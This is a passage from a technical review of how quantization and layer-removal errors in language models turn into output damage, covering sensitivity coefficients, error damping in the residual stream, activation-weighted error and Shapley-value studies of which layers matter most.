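where the hᵢⱼ are now second derivatives of perplexity. If everything after t² is the same for every direction u, it is a constant of the matrix, and that constant is α. If errors in different matrices don't interact, the total damage is the sum over matrices.

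One of the theorem's three assumptions is that the trained weights are at a minimum of perplexity, though unbiased rounding makes this assumption unnecessary. Another is that perplexity changes smoothly with the weights, since otherwise the expansion would not hold even for small errors. Models with ReLU strictly violate this second assumption because ReLU has a kink at zero, but averaging over many tokens should smooth out most of the effect.

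The third, much stronger assumption is that errors in different matrices don't interact, and that within a matrix, errors of the same size do equal harm in every direction. This can't be literally true. It would make every weight in a matrix equally sensitive, but Optimal Brain Damage works because weights differ in sensitivity. In the two-weight example, the harm from an error varied 19-fold with its direction.

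However, a weaker condition is enough for most rounding, namely that the error points in a random direction. The expected damage then depends only on the average curvature over all directions. In the example, the damages of 1.9 and 0.1 average 1.0, the same as if we ignored the interaction. A matrix has millions of weights, so the damage from a random error should almost always be close to the average. The coefficient then predicts the damage well, even though some directions are far more sensitive than others.

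The prediction should fail for methods that control the direction of their errors. GPTQ shifts its errors into directions that barely affect the matrix's output, so it can do less damage than random noise with the same squared weight error. Malinovskii and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to such methods. Their claim that the coefficients don't depend on the quantization method is therefore plausible for errors that resemble noise, but not for every method.

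To check the third assumption, Malinovskii and colleagues computed parts of the Hessian for OPT-125M, a small model with 72 weight matrices. The full Hessian for one of its smaller matrices would have more than 300 billion entries, so they sampled weights instead. One sample took 768 weights from a single matrix, and another took 25 from each of the 72. In every sample the large entries lay along the diagonal, which suggests that interactions between individual weights are weak. But the assumption also requires the diagonal entries within each matrix to be equal. Many weak interactions can also add up when the errors line up, and a sample of at most 1,800 weights might not reveal this.

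### Fifteen noise levels for each matrix

The formula for α contains the Hessian, so calculating it directly is hopeless for a large model. Malinovskii and colleagues estimate it by experiment:

1. Choose one weight matrix and leave the others unchanged.
2. Add Gaussian noise to every entry, with standard deviation t‖W‖/√n, where n is the number of entries. The expected squared relative error is then exactly t².
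3. Measure how much perplexity rises.
4. Repeat for 15 values of t within the range where the theorem should hold.
5. Fit a straight line through zero to the rises, with t² on the horizontal axis. Its slope is α.

If Δⱼ is the rise in perplexity at noise level tⱼ, the fitted slope is Σⱼ Δⱼtⱼ² / Σⱼ tⱼ⁴. For example, if squared errors (tⱼ²) of 0.005 and 0.010 raised perplexity by 0.21 and 0.39, the slope would be 0.00495 / 0.000125, or 39.6.

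Noise is useful because its size can be set exactly, whereas a real quantization method offers only a few error sizes. The procedure still takes a lot of computing. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven matrices each, so testing 15 noise levels requires 3,360 measurements, each on 287,000 tokens of WikiText-2.

Another version of the procedure needs no text, because it runs the models on random tokens and measures KL divergence instead of perplexity. Malinovskii and colleagues used the coefficients from each version to choose bit-widths for Llama 3.1 8B. At an average of 3.25 bits, the perplexities were almost the same, at 6.36 with text and 6.39 without. This suggests that the ordering of the coefficients doesn't depend much on the text, although different coefficients could also lead to similar bit-widths.

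They then tested the theorem by quantizing all of Llama 3.1 8B to between 2 and 8 bits with their own method, HIGGS. Predicted and measured perplexity agreed closely above about 3 bits and diverged below that. HIGGS first rotates the weights at random, which makes them approximately Gaussian, and then rounds them to a fixed set of levels. The squared relative error is therefore almost the same in every matrix and depends only on the levels.

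We can check the theorem against the published perplexities. For Gaussian weights, the best 16 levels (four bits) give a squared relative error of about 0.0095, and the best 19 give about 0.0068. With 16 levels, perplexity rose from 5.607 to 6.142, an increase of 0.535. If the increase is proportional to squared error, 19 levels should raise perplexity by 0.535 × 0.0068 / 0.0095, or about 0.38. The measured increase was 0.37.

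With four levels (two bits), the squared relative error is about 0.12, so the error is roughly a third the size of the weights.

An invented example shows how much the coefficients can matter. Suppose one layer has a coefficient of 40 and another has a coefficient of 4, and we round both to four bits:

0.0095 × 40 = 0.38

0.0095 × 4 = 0.038

The same local error raises perplexity ten times as much in the first layer as in the second. Because the rise grows with the square of the relative error, the second layer would need a relative error about 3.2 times as large to do equal damage (3.2² is about 10). The coefficients are useful for choosing bit-widths because they capture this difference between layers. A coefficient of 40 is exaggerated, though. The rise of 0.535 on Llama 3.1 8B implies that the model's coefficients add up to about 56, an average of 1.8 per layer.

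The weight error alone explains almost none of these differences. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of six models to a 4-bit format called NVFP4. The relative weight error was about 9.5% in all six (about 0.009 when squared) and barely varied between matrices. It was also 9.5% in untrained models with random weights. The differences in sensitivity between layers must therefore come from how the rest of the model responds to the error.

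### Inherited error and new error

When every layer has been rounded, each layer receives an input that is already wrong and adds an error of its own. Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, separate the two exactly for a simple chain of matrices. Let S be the vector in the original model, S′ the vector in the quantized model, and Δ = S − S′. Then

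Δₗ = WₗΔₗ₋₁ + (Wₗ − W′ₗ)S′ₗ₋₁

The first term is the inherited error after it has passed through the original weights. The second is the new error from rounding this layer.

In a chain of two layers with single weights 2 and 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Rounding the weights to 1.9 and 3.1 gives 5.89. The first layer's error is 0.1, which the second layer multiplies by 3 to give 0.3. Rounding the second weight contributes −0.1 × 1.9 = −0.19, which leaves a total error of 0.11.

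Correcting the first layer's weight to 2 would change the output to 3.1 × 2 = 6.2 and increase the error from 0.11 to 0.2. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) identifies the same mechanism in recent quantization methods that adjust each layer to cancel the error it inherits. The inherited and new errors may already partly cancel, so removing one leaves the other in full. Lower error at an early layer therefore doesn't guarantee lower error at the output.

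How much a matrix amplifies an error depends on the error's direction. The largest amplification is called the operator norm. Multiplying these norms over all layers gives a guaranteed limit on the final error, but this limit is usually far above the actual error, because real errors rarely point in the worst direction at every layer. Houache and colleagues instead use the average and variance of the amplification on actual data. They tested this on image models, so their results may not apply to language models. In practice, they also drop the inherited term, because computing it for every combination of bit-widths would take too long.

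### How trained language models damp errors

In the residual stream of a language model, an inherited error passes through each layer unchanged unless that layer's own output counteracts it. Let eₗ be the error in the stream after layer l, and nₗ the difference between what the quantized and original layers add. Then eₗ = eₗ₋₁ + nₗ, and

‖eₗ‖² = ‖eₗ₋₁‖² + ‖nₗ‖² + 2eₗ₋₁ · nₗ

If the new errors point in unrelated directions, the last term averages zero and the squared errors add up. If the new errors are also equal in size, the length of the total error grows with the square root of the number of layers. If a new error points partly against the inherited one, the last term is negative, and the total error grows more slowly or even shrinks. For example, an inherited error of (3, 0) and a new error of (−1, 2) add up to (2, 2), so the new error reduces the squared length from 9 to 8.

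Chen and colleagues measured these terms in Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, after rounding its weights to four bits. Over the first 48 layers, the last term cancelled 50.2% of the summed squared new errors. In a version with random weights, it cancelled at most 0.16% in any layer. That version's final error was 5.5 times as large as the trained model's, or 6.7 times relative to the size of the stream, although the weight errors were nearly identical. Models therefore acquire damping in training.

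A layer's output can also lengthen the vector in the stream, which makes an error of fixed size a smaller fraction of it. Chen and colleagues derived a similar formula for relative error, in which opposing errors cancelled 63.4% of the added error and changes in the stream's length offset another 18.4%.

They then interfered with the damping directly. In layers 17 to 48, they rotated each new error to be at right angles to the inherited error, without changing its size, so that the new error could no longer cancel any of the inherited one. The final relative error rose 2.94-fold. When they instead flipped every new error that opposed the inherited one, so that the layers amplified errors, the final relative error rose 8.41-fold. These tests are better evidence than the comparison with random weights, because a random model differs from a trained one in many other ways.

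The error a layer adds comes from its rounded weights and from its response to an input that earlier errors have changed. Chen and colleagues separated these two sources by running the quantized layer on the original model's input. The two were of similar size, but the response to the changed input accounted for 99.9% of the cancellation of earlier error. So the cancellation happens almost entirely because later layers react to an error in their input by partly undoing it, not because rounding errors happen to cancel one another.

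Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar effect in unquantized models. In five of seven major families of open models, adjacent layers systematically counteracted each other's contributions to the residual stream. This may be related to the damping of errors, but the damping is more consistent. In Qwen3-32B, the new error opposed the inherited one in 82.5% of layers, while the original model's layer outputs mostly pointed in the same direction as the stream they were added to.

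Chen and colleagues' results leave out the 0.28% of token positions where the length of the quantized model's stream differed most from the original. Damping was too weak to keep the two models close at those positions, and some of the outputs there were badly wrong. The same damping may also not occur after pruning many weights or removing a layer, which causes a much larger initial error than 4-bit rounding. Chen and colleagues rounded all layers at once, so their measurements don't show whether an error that starts in an early layer ends up larger than one that starts late. An early error passes through more layers, each of which could damp or amplify it.

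### From the final vector to the next token

Error that remains after the last layer affects the output only if it changes the token scores. A token's score depends on the final vector's length and on the angle between that vector and the token's row in the output matrix. In Qwen3-32B, the error mostly rotated the final vector, by an average of 12.5 degrees, and changed its length by only 3.7%. The angles between the vector and the rows changed by an average of only 0.159 degrees, about 1/79 of the vector's own rotation.

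This happens mostly because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so a random rotation barely changes the angle to a particular row. A completely random rotation would give an expected reduction of about 90-fold in Qwen3-32B, close to what Chen and colleagues measured. An error that points along the difference between the rows of the two leading tokens would not be reduced like this, which is one way a small change can alter which token ranks first.

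The score changes then determine the KL divergence. If the score of token v changes by Δz(v), and the original model gives it the probability p(v), then

KL(p‖q) = ln( Σ p(v) exp(Δz(v)) ) − Σ p(v) Δz(v) ≈ ½ × variance of Δz

where the variance weights each token by its original probability. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect, since the variance is zero. If there are two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising the second score by 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.01. If both have a probability of 0.5, the same change gives 0.03. The damage depends on the prediction as well as on the error.

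The formula also explains why large errors in the scores of unlikely tokens do little harm. In Qwen3-32B, the leading tokens had the smallest relative score errors, because their rows tend to lie closer to the final vector, so a rotation changes their scores by a smaller fraction. On three text collections, the average KL divergence was 0.045 to 0.090 and the loss rose by 0.019 to 0.040. Average accuracy on six tests fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but the model's top choice of next token changed at 8 to 13% of positions. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same preceding text, so these figures don't include the effect of a changed token on the text generated after it.

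## Does a larger error inside a layer mean more damage to the output?

Enlarging the error in one part of a model usually makes the output worse. But of two different parts, the one with the larger error may well do less damage. Two studies seem to disagree about whether local error predicts output damage, mostly because they made different comparisons. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, found rank correlations as high as 0.91 between local error and output damage. Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026), in *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, found that local error typically explained only 4.4% of the variance in damage.

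### Approximating a layer one token at a time

Yoo replaced a layer's entire update, including attention, with a map that uses only the token's own vector:

1. Record the residual stream before and after the layer, for tokens sampled from WikiText.
2. For a given token, find the 64 tokens whose vectors before the layer have the highest cosine similarity to its own, meaning that they point in the most similar directions.
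3. Fit a linear map T that takes those 64 vectors as close as possible to where the layer took them.
4. Replace the given token's vector after the layer with T(x), run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence from the original output.

The local error is the distance between T(x) and the true vector after the layer, divided by the length of the true vector. Because these vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, a linear map can normally fit 64 vectors exactly. The error therefore measures how much the layer's effect on this token differs from the effect predicted from similar tokens. Attention is one cause of this difference, because two tokens with similar vectors can have different text before them.

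The table gives the rank correlation between local error and KL divergence, averaged over each model's layers. The Mamba models move information between tokens without attention.

| Model | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.321 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.605 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.804 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.837 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.865 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.883 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.906 |

Yoo writes that the correlations reach about 0.95 in larger models, but the smallest Pythia model has the highest average. All seven models are very small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the result holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Yoo doesn't explain why DistilGPT2 does so much worse than the others.

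Yoo also split the results into cases with low, middle and high error, and repeated the test with a small neural network instead of the linear map.

| Cases | Linear: error | Linear: KL | Linear: correlation | Network: error | Network: KL | Network: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low error | 0.18 | 0.0006 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.0013 | 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.0027 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.0019 | 0.56 |
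| High error | 0.62 | 0.0075 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.0025 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.41 | 0.0036 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.0019 | 0.73 |

For the linear maps, the average damage grows roughly with the square of the error, as the Taylor expansion predicts. The average error is 3.4 times as large in the high group as in the low group, and the KL divergence is 12 times as large (3.4² is about 12). But within the high group the correlation is only 0.06, so the size of the error barely predicts which cases do the most damage. Splitting the data reduces the variation in error within each group, which tends to lower correlations, but the low group still has a correlation of 0.80.

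The small networks had slightly larger errors than the linear maps overall, but damaged the output about half as much. Two approximations of the same layers can therefore have similar errors and quite different effects, presumably because their errors point in different directions.

Yoo concludes that the computation most important to the output is concentrated in what the token-by-token map misses. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because almost any error does more damage as it grows. Showing that the missing part is especially important to the output would require comparing it with a random error of the same size, which Yoo did not do.

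### Rounding one attention matrix at a time

The attention part of a layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly each token attends to the tokens before it. The value matrix determines what information it collects from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

Dewage and colleagues rounded one of these matrices in one layer to three or four bits, measured perplexity on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2, and restored the matrix before rounding the next. They did this for every layer of nine models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They made 2,144 measurements with round-to-nearest and 1,664 with GPTQ, which they used on seven of the models, for a total of 3,808. They measured local error as the unsquared relative weight error.

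For each model and matrix type, they then fitted a straight line predicting damage from error, with one point per layer. R² is the share of the variance in damage that the line explains. With three-bit round-to-nearest, the median R² across the 36 combinations of nine models and four matrix types was 0.044. It was below 0.10 in 27 combinations and above 0.5 in only one, the value matrices of LLaMA-1-7B.

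The type of matrix mattered more. Errors in value matrices did the most damage in seven of the nine models, accounting for 38 to 51% of the total rise in perplexity (an equal share would be 25%). In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the value matrix accounted for more than 40% of the total, even though it is smaller than the query matrix. The exceptions were OPT-1.3B, where key matrices led with 39%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where output matrices led with 42%. In Qwen2.5-7B, value matrices led only narrowly, 38% to 37%. With GPTQ, the same type came first in five of seven models.

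Dewage and colleagues also report that a matrix's layer explains 15 to 36% of the variance in damage. That is more than its type explains (1 to 34%) in seven of the nine models, and more than its error explains (at most 2%) in all nine. But chance could account for most of the layer figure. A model with 32 layers has 128 attention matrices, four per layer. If we shuffled the measured damages at random among them, the layers' averages would still differ, and the layer would explain 31/127 of the variance on average, or 24%. The nine measured values average 25%. Allowing for the differences between matrix types lowers the chance figure to about 20%, so there may be a small real effect, but the four attention matrices in a layer don't seem to be much alike in sensitivity. For matrix type, the chance figure is only 2 to 3%, and eight of the nine models are well above it.

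### Different errors or different sensitivities?

Yoo mostly compared tokens passing through the same layer, and their errors varied widely. The errors varied little when Dewage and colleagues compared matrices of the same type after the same rounding. In the median combination of model and matrix type, the standard deviation of the error was 3.0% of its mean. Damage grows with the square of the error, so a difference of one standard deviation changes the damage by only about 6%. By the linearity theorem of Malinovskii and colleagues, any larger differences in damage must come from the matrices' sensitivity coefficients.

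The numbers mostly fit this explanation. If the coefficients had a standard deviation of 60% of their mean (an invented figure), errors that varied by 6% would explain only about (6/60)², or 1%, of the variance in damage. In the five combinations where the errors varied most, by 8 to 11%, they still explained only 1 to 11% of the variance. The coefficients must therefore vary far more than the errors do.

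Three of the four highest R² values come from matrices whose errors varied by less than 1%: the value matrices of LLaMA-1-7B (0.56) and LLaMA-2-7B (0.36) and the output matrices of GPT-J-6B (0.40). Such small variation could change the damage by about 2% at most, so it can't have caused the differences in damage. More likely, both the error and the sensitivity depend on something else that changes from layer to layer, such as the shape of the weight distribution.

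The variation in damage can't all come from the coefficients, either. Dewage and colleagues base their shares on the "total positive" rise in perplexity, which suggests that rounding some matrices lowered perplexity. A positive coefficient times a squared error can't be negative, so it can't account for a drop. The first-order terms of the Taylor expansion can push perplexity either way, and they may not average out on a short test text.

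Dewage and colleagues call their result a "clean falsification" of the idea that weight error measures sensitivity. This seems right if the idea is that, of two matrices, the one with the larger error matters more. But they didn't test whether a matrix does more damage when its own error grows. Their data would allow them to compare the damage from the same matrix at three and four bits, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. In their rounding formula, a three-bit step is 7/3 times as large as a four-bit step, so the damage should be about 5.4 times (7/3 squared) as large at three bits.

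Zhou, Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole models in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), using pairs of quantized models. In 98.3% of the 177 pairs that differed only in bit-width, the model with the smaller relative error in its residual stream also kept more of its accuracy on tasks. The same was true of 87 to 89% of the pairs that differed only in quantization method.

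For pairs of different-sized models, the result depended on how Zhou and colleagues summarized the error. The error of a typical coordinate gave the right order in 88 to 89% of pairs, but the total error over all coordinates did so in only 48%, no better than chance. A few very large coordinates can dominate the total, as one did in Whipp's fit of GPT-2's third layer.

How much an error grows as it passes through later layers also depends on the size of the model. In Qwen3 models rounded to three bits with GPTQ, the middle layers of the smaller models kept amplifying the error from earlier layers, while those of the larger models mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. The same local error could therefore do more damage in a smaller model.

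Adding noise of a fixed size is a more direct way to find differences in sensitivity, because it removes the differences in error. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) did this at two places in every layer, and reports that noise of the same relative size did more damage at the input to the feed-forward part's last matrix than at the input to the attention output matrix.

### Weighting errors by their inputs

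A weight error changes the output only when the input it multiplies is not zero, and it matters more when that input is large. Dewage and colleagues therefore also computed an activation-weighted error:

Ŝ = (1/m) Σᵢⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − Ŵᵢⱼ)² × average of xⱼ²

where m is the number of outputs and xⱼ is the input that weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies. Suppose two weights both have an error of 0.1, and the average squares of their inputs are 100 and 1. The first adds 1 to the sum and the second adds 0.01, whereas plain weight error counts them equally. If the inputs average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, Ŝ is the expected squared error per output.

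For value matrices, the median R² rose from 0.06 with plain weight error to 0.20 with activation-weighted error. The improvement was largest in LLaMA-3-8B (from 0.06 to 0.63) and Mistral-7B (from 0.06 to 0.51). For query, key and output matrices, the median stayed at 0.04 to 0.05. Dewage and colleagues suggest that value matrices differ because their errors reach the attention output through a weighted average, which is linear, while query and key errors first pass through the softmax function. But the output matrix also acts linearly, and activation weighting didn't help there, so linearity can't be the whole explanation.

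For round-to-nearest, the inputs were measured on the same text as perplexity, so the score may predict damage less well on other text. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves that, even with two inputs and one output, whichever of two sets of rounded weights has the smaller output error on the calibration set can have the larger error on a new input. This can happen when nearly all the calibration inputs lie along one direction. Weight errors in other directions then add almost nothing to the calibration error, but they can add much more to the error on a new input that lies partly along those directions.

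Zhou and colleagues measured how much the input text matters. They split the ratio of signal to error in a matrix's output into three parts: the size of the weights relative to their errors, how strongly the inputs line up with the weights, and how strongly they line up with the errors. The first part doesn't depend on the text, but the ratio was still worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, than on WikiText-2 or a commonsense test, mainly because its inputs lined up more closely with the weight errors.

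Separating the size of weight errors from their alignment with the inputs also helps to compare quantization methods. At three bits, AWQ had fairly small weight errors, but they lined up closely with the inputs, which cancelled part of the advantage of their small size. SpQR, which stores some sensitive weights at higher precision, had smaller weight errors and weaker alignment.

Output error can still be a useful guide to which layers to correct. In a Llama model rounded to three bits, *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) finds the largest relative output errors in layers 7 to 14 of 28. Adding small trained corrections to only the first half of the layers, which includes this range, recovered more performance in every language tested than adding them to all layers, with half the added parameters. The layers with the largest errors were also fairly early, so part of the benefit may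 come from their position.

### Structured error and random noise

The errors discussed so far differed in location or size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) held both fixed in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They rounded the residual stream at one layer and compared the effect with that of random errors of the same size at the same place.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu's quantizer sets the step size from the largest entry in a token's vector. With three bits, it has three positive levels, three negative levels and zero. If the largest entry is 30, the step is 10, and every entry between −5 and 5, a range they call the deadzone, becomes zero. An entry of 4 has an error of −4, and an entry of −3 has an error of +3. Each error cancels the original value, so together the errors delete part of the signal.

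They compared the real error with two substitutes. One was Gaussian noise with the same average squared size in each coordinate. The other kept the size of every error but chose its sign at random. To test whether the model could still use its context, they gave it a sequence of random tokens and checked whether it could copy the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The table shows the median share of the original accuracy that remained at three bits across four models.

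| Error in the residual stream | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 68% |
| Real error with random signs | 70% |

Across 12 models, the real three-bit error also led to a median perplexity 37 times that of the matched Gaussian noise. At four bits the median ratio was 2.25, but it ranged from 1.01 in Pythia-70M to 356 in Pythia-12B. At six and eight bits the median ratio was 1.00, so rounding at these precisions did about as much harm as the matched noise.

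Developers often rotate the vectors before rounding, which spreads large entries over all coordinates. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this with four-bit rounding of the inputs to every weight matrix in five models. With rotation, Gaussian noise caused 81 to 121% as much damage as the real error on the copying test, and the size of the error predicted the damage better than it did without rotation. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the error averages zero, roughly doubles the squared error. It multiplied the rise in loss by 2.5 in Llama-3.2-3B (from 0.12 to 0.30), by 2.4 in Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.3 in Gemma-2-2B.

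### A loss that is steep in one direction

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, with values 1 and 3, and that errors e₁ and e₂ raise the loss by

(3e₁ + e₂)²

The loss is steep in the direction (3, 1) and flat in the direction (1, −3), where the effects of the two errors cancel.

Deleting both values by setting them to zero gives the error (−1, −3) and raises the loss by (−3 − 3)² = 36. Flipping the sign of the second error gives (−1, 3), which is the same size in each coordinate but raises the loss by (−3 + 3)² = 0. If the signs are random, the loss rises by 18 on average, so deletion raises it twice as much as random error of the same size. If n coordinates contribute equally and all push the loss the same way, deletion raises it n times as much. A real residual stream has thousands of coordinates, so the difference can be very large.

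A formula that ignores interactions, like the one in Optimal Brain Damage, would keep only 9e₁² + e₂² and predict damage of 18 for both errors, although the true damages are 36 and 0. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested a formula of this kind, which adds up each coordinate's squared error times its sensitivity. It would predict equal damage from the real error and the version with random signs, but they measured different damage at three bits. Errors at three bits are also large enough for higher-order terms to matter, so the missing interactions may not explain the whole difference.

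In the example, the first coordinate is smaller but more sensitive. An error of 1 there raises the loss by 9, while the same error in the second coordinate raises it by 1. In real models, Sathyanarayanan and Xu estimated each coordinate's sensitivity from the average squared slope of the loss and compared it with the coordinate's typical size. The rank correlation ranged from −0.84 to 0.68, with a median of −0.05. A median of 27% of the 64 most sensitive coordinates were also among the 64 largest, compared with about 3% expected by chance in a stream with 2,048 coordinates. Large coordinates are therefore over-represented among the most sensitive, but protecting only the largest would miss most of the sensitive ones.

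The example also explains the results of the two studies of local error. When errors point in roughly the same direction, larger ones do more damage, so ranking tokens by error works, as it did for most of Yoo's models. If the errors point in many directions, an error of length 1 can raise the loss by anything from 0 to 10. This may be why the correlation disappeared where the linear maps fitted worst. For Dewage and colleagues' matrices, the steepness itself differs from one matrix to the next and can't be inferred from the size of the error.

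A real error can also be less harmful than noise of the same size. Before rounding, Llama-3.2-3B answered 777 of 2,000 factual questions correctly. It lost 227 of those answers with rotation and four-bit rounding, and 506 with Gaussian noise of the same overall size. Perplexity was almost the same in both cases (8.84 and 8.94). Randomizing the signs of the real error raised the loss only slightly, to 242 answers. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that the way the real error's size was spread across coordinates protected the answers. In the two-coordinate example, moving an error of 1 from the second coordinate to the first leaves its size unchanged but multiplies the damage by nine.

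## Which layers can a model least afford to lose?

The size of an error poorly predicts the damage it does, so the surest way to find a model's most important layers is to remove them one at a time and measure how the output changes. In most models researchers have tested this way, removing the first layer ruins the output, and the last layer often matters too. Removing any one of the other layers usually has little effect on multiple-choice test scores. Some middle layers are exceptions, but which ones depends on the model and the task.

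### The 2024 case against deep layers

In March 2024, two groups reported that language models could lose many of their deeper layers with little harm to their performance. Gromov and colleagues removed runs of consecutive layers from seven models, then briefly retrained each model to repair the mismatch, a step they call healing. As they removed longer runs, accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came once they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

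Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B without retraining it. The model's MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 52.2 according to the paper's introduction, or to 54.7 according to its results table.

The same papers also found damage that MMLU scores did not reflect. When Llama-2-7B lost 27% of its layers, its MMLU score only fell from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on a summarization test fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a quantized version of the same model, a similar cut raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 while MMLU stayed at 43. The model only has to rank the right answer first among four options on each MMLU question, so it can answer correctly even when its probabilities are badly distorted.

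Gromov and colleagues also found that removing any layers made Llama-2-70B worse on two other tests, the mathematics problems of GSM8K and the commonsense test HellaSwag. They suggested that shallow layers store knowledge while deep ones do more complicated computations, such as reasoning.

### The cosine score as a local error

Both groups chose which layers to remove by how little each one turns the vector in the residual stream. Men and colleagues' score for layer l is

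score = 1 − cos(xₗ, xₗ₊₁)

averaged over tokens, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors before and after the layer. Gromov and colleagues used the angle itself, divided by π, and measured it across a whole run of layers at the last token of each text.

This score, which papers often call "importance" or "relevance", is a local error. Skipping a layer passes on xₗ instead of xₗ + fₗ(xₗ), and the score measures the angle between the two. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the cosine is 0.995 and the score is 0.005. If the stream is only (1, 0), the same addition gives a score of 0.29. For a small update at right angles to the stream, the score is about half the squared relative error. The score ignores changes in length, so a layer that turned (10, 0) into (20, 0) would score zero.

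Late layers tend to score low. Men and colleagues attribute this to pre-normalization, the usual practice of rescaling the stream before each part of a layer processes it. Because of the rescaling, a layer's output doesn't grow with the stream, but the stream keeps growing as layers add to it. Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The stream entering layer l then has length √l, and the layer's score is 1 − √(l / (l + 1)), which is 0.29 for the first layer and 0.01 for the fiftieth.

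Men and colleagues derived the effect for models with random weights, but they also found that the inputs and outputs of deep layers in trained models are highly similar. *Curse of Depth*, as summarized in *Void in Language Models* (2025), gives a related explanation in which the growth of the residual stream pushes deep layers towards passing on their input unchanged, so they contribute little to training.

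The last layer doesn't fit this explanation. Removing it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Most of the damage came from losing the feed-forward part. Removing only that part raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only the attention part raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues think the final feed-forward part works with the output matrix to choose the next token. There is also no later layer to reduce any error introduced there.

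### Shapley values and cornerstone layers

Removing layers one at a time can underestimate the importance of layers that can compensate for each other's loss. Suppose a model has three layers, A, B and C, and scores 40 points above chance. It needs A and at least one of B and C. Removing only B or only C doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it to chance.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, takes such backups into account. We start with no layers, add them one by one, and record how much each addition raises the score. We then average each layer's contribution over every possible order.

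| Order of adding | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 26.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

B and C now get some credit, and the three values add up to the full 40 points. For n layers, the value of layer i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

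where S runs over all sets of the other layers, |S| is the number of layers in S, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the layers in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before i.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated these values on six multiple-choice tests. They counted the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately, so the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B gave them 64 parts and 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. They reduced this to about 250 by removing at most four parts at a time, all adjacent. They reasoned that a model missing many of its layers does no better than guessing, and that neighbouring layers interact most.

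This shortcut makes the estimates much closer to single-removal results than to true Shapley values. If B and C in the example were far apart in a deep model, the method would never remove both together, so each would get a value of zero. The estimates can therefore identify parts that a nearly complete model needs, but they can't detect when distant layers back each other up.

Zhang and colleagues call the parts with unusually high values "cornerstone layers". The table lists the three in each model and the average drop in accuracy when the researchers removed a single part.

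| Model | Cornerstones | Share of total Shapley value | Drop without one cornerstone | Drop without one other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Attention and feed-forward of layer 1, feed-forward of layer 2 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | Attention and feed-forward of layer 1, feed-forward of layer 4 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Attention and feed-forward of layer 1, feed-forward of layer 2 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

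Three parts of Llama-3-8B would account for only 4.7% of the total value if all its parts were equally valuable. Removing one cornerstone usually reduced the Llama models' scores to chance level. Mixtral, whose feed-forward parts each contain eight alternative networks called experts, stayed above chance on five of the six tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using only a few experts per token keeps the model from relying too heavily on any one part. But the comparison included only one such model, so other differences in training could explain the result equally well.

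### A map of a very small model

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, found much more extreme differences between the layers of SmolLM2-135M, a model with 30 layers and 135 million parameters. Losing a layer changed perplexity by −0.6% to +63,419%, depending on the layer. The largest increase took perplexity from 22.6 to about 14,400.

In what the paper calls ablation, Wietrzykowski replaced each layer's weights with the average of the weights in the layers before and after it. Another experiment added random noise to a layer's weights, half as large as their typical spread. The table compares the two experiments for some of the layers, which the paper numbers from 0 to 29.

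| Layer | Change in perplexity with averaged weights | Perplexity with noise (original 22.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 38.6 |
| 1 | +2,737% | 54.7 |
| 8 | +2,396% | 58.4 |
| 10 | +9,871% | 58.7 |
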